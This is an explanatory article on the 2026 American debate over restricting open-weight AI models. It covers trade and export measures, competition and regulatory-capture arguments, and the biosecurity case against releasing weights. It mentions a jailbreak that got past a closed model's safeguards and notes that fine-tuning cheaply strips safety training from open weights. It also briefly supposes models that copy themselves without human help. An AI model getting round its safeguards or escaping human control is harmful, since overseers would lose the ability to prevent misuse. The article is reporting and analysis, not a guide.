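# Restricting open-weight AI models: competition, safety and the comparison with PC clones

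## Open-weight models and the American dispute of 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the file, run the model and, with some skill, change it. Most of the best-known systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Their weights stay on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers send requests and get answers.

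In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best closed American models and cost far less to use, and promised to publish its weights. Officials in the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open-weight models. Critics accused them of shielding the leading American laboratories from cheaper competition, while others argued that the danger was real because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Personal computing offers a partial precedent. In the 1980s other makers cloned the IBM PC and sold cheaper machines that ran the same software, and governments also restricted trade in computers. Whether that history supports the charge of protectionism depends a good deal on what open weights let people do and what a government restricts.

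### What the holder of the weights can do

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A model of that size needs specialised hardware, though others are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Anyone who has the file can run the model, inspect it, train it further and pass it on. When users run it on their own machines, the developer sees none of their data and has no control over how they use it, as Dawn explains. Researchers can inspect the internal workings that a closed service hides. The licence sets the legal limits on further training and redistribution. Z.ai, another Chinese start-up, released its GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI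 Models*. However, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cautions that published weights do not always come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute them.

In exchange, the developer gives up control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described monitoring its closed model Fable 5 to detect and shut down attacks, keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and finally removing the model from every customer at once. Moonshot can do none of this to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, which would keep working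 even if Moonshot stopped serving the model from its own computers. Supporters of open weights regard this lack of control as the main attraction, because no single company then decides who may use a model.

Many customers use open-weight models without downloading the weights. They rent a model from a cloud company or reach it through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. These hosts can monitor and refuse requests much as the developer of a closed model can. But if one host refuses a customer, the customer can go to another or download the weights.

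Journalists, officials and companies often call open-weight models "open-source". In ordinary software, that term means that the programmers have published the source code, from which anyone can rebuild the program. Open-weight developers may publish much less. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weight files are public, so that people can download, run and adapt it, though the training data, complete code and training process may stay private. Outsiders may therefore be unable to rebuild the model from scratch.

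The usual way to alter an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. This changes its behaviour with a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model by fine-tuning Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to Uren (2026) in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Sergey Nikolenko, a mathematician whom Kommersant interviewed for *Победа открытых весов*, pointed out that fine-tuning can also get round a model's safety measures, and that the developer cannot then take the weights back.

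Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"), so that the student picks up much of the teacher's behaviour without the same training. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Many firms distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. A firm can also send a competitor's closed model many questions and train on the answers. American officials accused Moonshot of doing this, which brought distillation into a trade dispute.

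### Four kinds of restriction

"Restriction" has covered measures that help and hurt quite different people.

1. A release ban forbids developers in the country to publish weights. An American one would bind firms that give models away, such as Meta and Nvidia, and would leave every Chinese model where it is.
2. A use restriction forbids people in the country to use foreign weights, or discourages them from it. It takes customers away from the foreign developer and so helps domestic sellers directly. The files stay on the internet, however, and somebody planning a cyberattack has little reason to respect a procurement rule.
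3. A test requirement makes release depend on capability testing, a check for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much turns on who must submit a model and what follows a bad result. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards after launch, whereas the developer of an open one has to act on the result before publication or not at all.
4. An input control limits what developers need in order to build a model: chips, rented computing power, and access to stronger models whose answers they could distil. It may slow models that do not exist yet. It does nothing about weights already published.

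The last of these differs from the others in timing, which matters a great deal for open weights. Developers lose control at publication, and after that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

These kinds of restriction are harder to separate in practice than in theory because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin's list for September 2026 includes GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, but no American model. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A use restriction aimed at China would therefore affect most of the best open models, whatever policymakers thought of openness.

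The nearest American precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much weaker than a release ban. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model. Each larger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it.

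### The June order

The later decision about open models rests on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not mention open weights. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for the publication or release of new models.

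That assurance limits only the section that contains it, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. Because screening users by nationality was difficult, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

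The department did not publish the letter, so the reasons for it are known mainly from Anthropic, the company it harmed. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model to bypass its safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, but that this action did not meet that standard.

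A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, according to The National Law Review. OpenAI meanwhile accepted government approval of customers for its new GPT-5.6. Dawn reported that this applied to every customer, while The National Law Review reported that it applied only to some.

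All this applied to closed models, so it belongs to none of the four kinds of restriction, but it still bears on the dispute. Businesses had now seen the best American models become unavailable overnight because of an unpublished letter, while they could download and keep GLM-5.2, which came out the same month. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that depending on one specific frontier model makes a product much less reliable. In August, five Democratic senators warned Trump against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems when Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable, as The Business Times reported in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*.

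### Kimi K3 and the options of July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Most of that month's argument in Washington therefore took place before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July, set off the argument. It described four measures that parts of the administration had drawn up or considered in 2025, and renewed interest in them after Kimi K3. Its account of the deliberations relies on unnamed people, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions. Just Security later reported other ideas that officials had floated, also without naming the officials. Every measure in the table is a use restriction.

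| Option | What it would do | Basis of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that Americans may not supply without a licence | Axios, one unnamed source; later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by name |
| Advisory | Have the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office warn companies off Chinese models | Axios, same unnamed source |
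| Hosting liability | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | Axios, same unnamed source |
| Supply-chain rule | Turn the Commerce Department's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Axios, a second unnamed source |
| Procurement rules | Use the government's own purchasing against Chinese models, up to a ban in government systems | Axios, unnamed; Just Security, no source given |
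| Emergency powers | Declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions that involve Chinese models | Just Security, no source given |

The first option is legally odd because the Entity List governs what Americans send to a listed firm, not what they download from it. Just Security therefore called applying export controls to imports a "puzzling idea". Axios nonetheless reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. If it did, the caution of corporate lawyers would probably be as much the reason as the wording of the rules. One of the unnamed sources similarly said of the options as a whole that no outright ban was necessary, because procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure would get companies to drop Chinese models more slowly but more durably than a ban would.

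None of the 2025 plans had taken effect. Axios wrote that officials wary of regulation had killed them, and that some of those officials had since left. Reuters gave a slightly different account of the Entity List, relayed in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. It reported that an interagency committee approved adding the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the administration then held back. This account also comes from unnamed sources.

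Within days officials were speaking on the record, though more about theft than openness. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, in a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration accused Moonshot of having copied Fable 5 this way. Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that did so. This is the strongest public evidence that any of the options in the table was under consideration in July.

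Moonshot denied the accusation, and the release dates support its denial with respect to Fable 5. That model was available for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. Just Security reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had concluded from this timeline that Fable 5 had probably not been used as a teacher model. The dates do not show whether Moonshot had drawn on older American models. Kratsios also accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

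Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and others in the technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter asking policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that on 27 July, the day Moonshot published its weights, Amodei wrote that his company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models and asked instead for mandatory tests and two input controls.

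### The decision of 4 August

The White House completed the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 in early August. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of its contents. On Tuesday 4 August, government staff privately briefed employees of Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI on the framework. Several news organisations then reported that it leaves out open-weight models.

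Reports of the exemption rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may well be the same people. Reuters, carried in The Business Times, cited two. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three. Bloomberg, carried in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, cited people familiar with the matter. The only person on the record is Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

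The reports also differ on whose models are exempt. Bloomberg's sources referred to Chinese open-weight models, Xinhua, citing American media, referred to American ones, and Reuters referred to open-weight models in general, with Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples. Most likely, origin does not matter. Axios, which gave the most specific description of the text, reported that the framework rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models "once they've been released". Taken literally, this protects published weights but does not address the weeks before publication. Xinhua also cited a Wall Street Journal report that models exempt at first might come under review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

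The exemption seems to have changed little in the short run. The tests are voluntary, so developers of open models escaped no obligation. They are also meant for models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and a joint British and American government evaluation in late July had placed Kimi K3 significantly below other frontier models in that area. The framework covers only testing and did not address the restrictions on use considered in July, which had caused the alarm. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" still under separate negotiation. Kommersant, whose headline translates as "Victory of open weights", presented the decision as the result of the industry's letter. The American reports from that week do not make this connection, and the letter had argued against bans, which the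 framework never contained.

### October to December

China made the next move towards restricting weights. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 items to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports, with 14 banned and 26 requiring a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam counts 23 that concern AI. The draft thresholds include training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two trillion parameters or more, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second. The rules would not restrict access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

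It is uncertain whether the final rules will treat publishing weights as an export. If they do, they will come close to banning the release of the strongest Chinese models, and American users will lose future versions of models that officials in Washington had considered keeping from them. ChinaTalk observes that the meaning of "export" is much less clear for a model than for a piece of metal, and reads the interim registration duty, which took effect immediately, partly as a way for regulators to find out what it means for models. Public comment on the draft ran until 15 November.

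Washington's own formal step was to control an input to AI models. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which The National Law Review describes in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule goes beyond earlier controls on chip shipments by requiring a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. The same rule finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the old licence requirement for closed weights.

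A few days later, the House Homeland Security Committee's Republicans and the House select committee on China published a report on American dependence on Chinese open-weight models. According to Uren, it recommends tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, as well as help for American open-weight developers, since companies without a good domestic alternative will keep turning to Chinese models. He finds it vague about the specific risks of using those models. The firms it examined were already taking precautions. DoorDash, for example, told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

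On 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy" was to strongly support open-weight models. The same report, published by The Straits Times as *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, said the government was still considering tougher action against Chinese open-weight models. Meanwhile, American companies kept releasing their own. In early December, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (UA.News, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Amazon had released its first open-weight model and that Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family.

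## The case that restrictions protect incumbents

Opponents say restrictions would benefit the leading closed laboratories, whatever reasons officials give for them. Start-ups, chipmakers, free-market writers and one of Trump's advisers made this argument in July 2026. They were not all discussing the same restriction, and the argument is much stronger against some kinds of restriction than others.

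### What the critics wrote

Start-ups were the first to write to the administration. In a letter sent on 22 July, Y Combinator, a prominent backer of new companies, and 178 other founders and companies warned that denying American start-ups models available abroad would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence", as quoted by JP Schnapper-Casteras in an article for the Atlantic Council. The burden would fall only on Americans, because their foreign competitors could keep using the models. The letter came from the newly formed Little Tech Association, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. One member, Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" after a ban, which he called "great for Anthropic".

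The signatories cited a survey of founders in their network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models to power their products. That shows that use is common, but not how many founders could switch to closed models. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* suggests that many could. In that survey, 45% of respondents used open-weight models, and more than nine in ten of those also used closed ones. Most such firms would still have a supplier immediately after a ban, though some might not be able to afford its prices.

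The open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others followed two days later. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights create competition among model developers and among firms that sell chips, services and applications, which lowers costs and spreads the gains. Customers who can run a model themselves are also less likely to be locked into one provider. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

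This larger letter never mentions China. The start-ups had asked Washington to leave Chinese models available, but a company could sign this letter and still want action against Moonshot. The signatories even allowed for such action by accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern.

Other critics were blunter about who would benefit. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, warned in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that start-ups would have to rely on a few closed services, "with pricing set by the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". Stout (2026) wrote in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, on the blog Truth on the Market, that a ban would give a small group of American firms "a legally protected moat". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government favouritism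 towards one kind of model a greater risk at present than any security threat from open models.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, has made this charge the longest. He calls it regulatory capture, meaning that rules made in the public's name come to serve the firms they regulate. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, warned of "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). His main objection is to a system in which American companies would need Washington's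 permission to release a model or sell a chip, rather than to a ban on Chinese models.

### Taking away the cheap substitute

The simplest way restrictions could protect incumbents is by letting them raise prices. A closed laboratory can charge a customer no more than the price of the next-best option plus the value to that customer of its own model's better work. Suppose a firm can do a month's work with an open model for $400, and a closed model would save it another $300 in staff time. The laboratory can then charge up to $700. If the government takes the open model away, the limit depends on the price of the next alternative, probably another closed model. If an equally good one costs $1,000, the first laboratory can raise its price by up to $300 without improving its model.

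Open weights limit prices particularly well because any cloud company can host them, and a host that charges much more than its computing costs will lose customers to another. But closed laboratories also compete with each other. If the other closed model in the example already costs $650, the ban makes no difference to this customer. A ban's effect on prices therefore depends on how hard closed laboratories compete and how good the remaining open models are. A ban on Chinese models would leave American ones in place, so it would do less damage as those improved.

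Both sides agree that restrictions would protect incumbents from competition. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that a ban on the use of Chinese open models by American businesses "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal".

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of why governments grant such protection in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed action against substitutes among the favours they want from the state, giving the example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. Industries often succeed because a few firms each gain a lot and will pay for lobbying, while each customer loses too little to bother organising.

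Chinese open models are the equivalent of margarine in this case, but the customers don't fit Stigler's theory well. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) describes a rift between the companies that sell advanced AI and the companies that buy it. The buyers include some very large firms, which organised within days. The closed laboratories also have powerful investors. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), and their investors stand to lose if cheap models undercut the two companies. Because both sides have so much money, Stigler's theory gives less reason than usual to expect the incumbents to win.

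### Costs that weigh most on small developers

A testing requirement could protect incumbents even if it applied to everyone equally. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt (2026) that safety testing is important, but that once the law requires it, it can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. He gave no figure for the expense, but suppose, for illustration, that tests, paperwork and legal advice cost every developer $10 million a year.

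| Developer | Yearly income | Cost as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | $10 billion in sales | 0.1% |
| Start-up that sells access to its own model | $20 million in sales | 50% |
| Non-profit group that gives its weights away | $5 million in grants | 200% |

The laboratory can recover the money by raising its prices by 0.1 per cent. The start-up would have to raise its prices by 50 per cent without losing any customers. The group doesn't charge for its model, so it can't recover the money by raising prices, and the companies that host the model may not owe it anything.

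Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. The firm profits if it can raise its price by more than the increase in its cost per unit, which is possible when the measure burdens its competitors more heavily. It can gain even if those competitors stay in business, as long as they sell less or charge more. In the example, if the start-up's difficulties let the laboratory raise its prices by 1% without losing sales, the laboratory takes in an extra $100 million and spends $10 million of it on compliance.

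Whether testing protects incumbents depends largely on who has to take the tests. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and academia. Start-ups and non-profit groups would then be exempt unless they had built something close to the frontier, and developers that get that far are usually well funded. Weber and Renbarger cite a Bloomberg report that Moonshot was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. A company of that size would be unlikely to give up its business to avoid spending $10 million a year.

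Modified models are a harder case. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, and the same question applies to a test requirement. If every fine-tuned version of a powerful model counts as a new model, incumbents would benefit, because a small firm that has spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would pay the same fixed cost as the laboratory that trained the original. If modified versions do not count, the test would be weaker, because somebody could publish a model that passes and leave others to remove its safeguards.

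A rule could also shut out open models while costing closed laboratories almost nothing. If the law required every developer to monitor how people use its model, or to be able to withdraw it, closed laboratories would already comply, but a developer that publishes its weights could not, however much it spent. Amodei did not ask for such a rule, and wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk. But a general duty to keep control of a model would amount to a ban on releasing weights, even if the law never mentioned them.

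### Uncertainty in place of a ban

Officials might get much of the effect of a ban without issuing one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", wrote in July that he expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on users of Chinese models. He expected every agency to "issue soft law that creates FUD", or guidance without legal force that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt. Weber and Renbarger, who quote him, wondered whether he also wanted this to happen. Sacks called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" "completely unacceptable".

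The threat of a ban might keep customers with closed laboratories even if the government never prohibits anything. As a rough example, suppose that a bank would save $200,000 a year by using a Chinese model, but would have to spend $3 million to rebuild its systems in a hurry if the government prohibited the model. If the bank's lawyers put the chance of a ban at 10% a year, the expected cost is $300,000 a year, so the bank does better to stay with a closed model. American closed models carry political risk too, as Anthropic's customers found out in June.

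Stout objects that this method would let the government protect an industry without proving anything. A domestic industry that complains of dumping, the sale of foreign goods below cost, normally has to produce evidence of underpricing and injury. He adds that the dumping argument "nearly defeats itself" when the product is free, because a laboratory that gives its models away will struggle to recoup its losses by raising prices later. But a laboratory could keep its next model closed once it had won customers, so this is less certain than he suggests.

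A vague threat may also be harder to fight in court than a ban, because an agency's warning gives a company much less to challenge. Stout points out that a ban on a free model file under the main emergency-powers statute would run into an exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the TikTok restrictions in 2020.

### What the signatories stand to gain

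The companies that opposed restrictions also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, concluded that everyone commenting on the ban had a business interest in preventing it.

Much of that interest comes from a familiar strategy in the technology industry. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company therefore gains if its product's complement becomes a commodity, something many suppliers sell at close to cost. In discussing the letter, Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky's summary of the strategy: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

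Nvidia is the clearest case. AI models run on its chips, so cheaper models lead to more use and more chip sales. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Open models would spread demand over many smaller buyers who cannot build their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, shared the letter in his first post on X.

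Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run AI models. When a customer runs an open model, the cloud company need not share the income with a closed laboratory. But the cloud companies' interests are mixed, because Amazon and Microsoft, along with Nvidia, are also the largest corporate investors in AI firms, according to PitchBook data that Weber and Renbarger report. Meta makes its money from advertising, so its open Llama models could undercut closed competitors without hurting its main business, as the Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes.

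Start-ups buy models to build into their products, so they have an interest in lower prices. Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Start-up investors share that interest. Emergence Capital's *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* (2026) lists falling costs and the freedom to fine-tune among the firm's reasons for signing.

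The argument about competition can still be right despite these interests. Buyers who want lower prices are the people competition law is supposed to help. Nvidia's interest is more of a problem for the argument, because when one part of an industry becomes highly competitive, the savings can go to whichever neighboring supplier faces the least competition. Cheap models might therefore benefit Nvidia more than the people who use them.

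OpenAI and Google signed a letter against restrictions, a few days late, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This seems strange if restrictions benefit closed laboratories, since these are two of the three leading ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, after its own experience with GPT-5.6, feared that the government would decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had also published an open-weight model.

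Signing required little of them, though, because the letter binds nobody, does not defend Chinese models by name, and allows for action against unlawful copying. Days earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google asks for in private.

Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes it as left alone to defend a business model that all three companies still depend on. Amodei gave a different reason for not signing. He agreed with much of the letter, including the claim that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers.

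### Benefit, motive and justification

The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of this sort in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the American laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for the day. The Baptists make the respectable public argument for the laws, and the bootleggers, who profit from them, have every reason to encourage the politicians who act on it.

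People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often cite this story, but it doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A safety rule can enrich the largest firms and still be worth having. Drug trials are expensive and surely favour big pharmaceutical companies, yet few people would want to buy untested medicines. A sincere campaigner can also bring about a rule that does nothing except enrich incumbents.

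Motive therefore matters less than the July argument assumed. Sacks has conceded that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group. Good intentions behind a required test don't help a start-up that cannot afford it. It is more useful to ask whether a rule reduces a real danger, and whether another rule could do so with less benefit to the incumbents.

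A restriction on the use of Chinese models does badly by this standard if its purpose is to prevent attacks. Amodei wrote that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His statement deserves some weight because it goes against his interest, as he runs one of the companies that would profit most from a ban. Officials might still defend a narrower restriction on other grounds, such as keeping a model they distrust out of government systems.

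Mandatory tests do better if they apply only to highly capable models and open models can pass them. The objection about fixed costs then comes down to thresholds, exemptions and who pays. The government could run the tests at its own expense, which would remove most of the burden in the table but not the cost of delay.

The dispute over distillation is harder to settle. Masnick argues that Amodei revealed his motive by asking for a crackdown on it. Tests would catch a dangerous model however it was trained, Masnick reasons, so the crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hobbles cheaper competitors. This holds if the danger is that criminals will misuse a published model. But Amodei's main stated fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war and repression. American tests would not reach a model that the Chinese army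 kept to itself, while limits on distillation might slow its development.

Stout replies that the closed laboratories can see suspicious accounts and query patterns long before any regulator can, and should protect their own services. If the government restricted open models instead, it would shield the laboratories from the consequences of poor security and give them less reason to improve it. His argument allows for enforcement against fraudulent accounts, but it is an argument against broader limits on distillation, which could also restrict an American start-up that trains a small model on answers it has paid for.

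## The case that releasing weights is dangerous

Amodei is the best-known advocate of the view that some open-weight models are too dangerous to release, though many independent researchers accept most of its premises.

1. Some AI models have, or soon will have, abilities that would help a person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
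3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
4. The developer cannot undo a release.
5. So beyond some level of ability, one mistaken release does more harm than many useful releases do good.

Premises 2 to 4 apply to nearly every open-weight model, including harmless ones. The argument therefore supports restricting only open-weight models above some level of ability.

The case that releasing weights is dangerous also assumes that a release gives people something they could not get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The think tank CNAS (2026) prefers to judge Chinese systems "in absolute terms", by what they can do. Both measures are needed, because a model can be very dangerous and still add little risk if equally dangerous ones are already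 available.

### Motive and ability

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Somebody able to make a deadly virus probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. But neither he nor the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, used a contagious agent. Amodei believes making one was beyond them. He fears that an AI model could guide an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months, correcting mistakes.

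According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Those are the company's own measurements, and a very small chance would remain very small even if doubled. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), calls getting information out of a model "one small step" towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers cannot safely test the whole process, so they test parts of it and infer the rest.

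Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who might want to kill at random may not have the patience for a project that takes months, or may prefer other kinds of violence. He considers this flimsy protection, since the motive for such a project "only has to materialize once".

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most years would pass without an attack, and nearly all the deaths would come from a rare pandemic. The post counts 30 million deaths from COVID-19, so its estimate implies an added chance of about 0.3% a year of a pandemic that size. Elsewhere it puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%", which shows that the estimate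 is rough.

Even so, its author did not want to campaign against such releases, because they expected open models to help outside researchers make later, more powerful systems safe. They thought this would probably save more lives than the releases would take, but that the balance would change once models could speed up AI research by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help. So someone can accept all four premises, expect a terrible death toll and still set the limit higher than Amodei might.

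### What the developer can no longer do

Few dispute that people can remove safeguards. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found removal "pretty trivial and low-cost". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that protective techniques can at best make harmful changes harder work, because enough further training can undo any safeguard.

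A developer may do better by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

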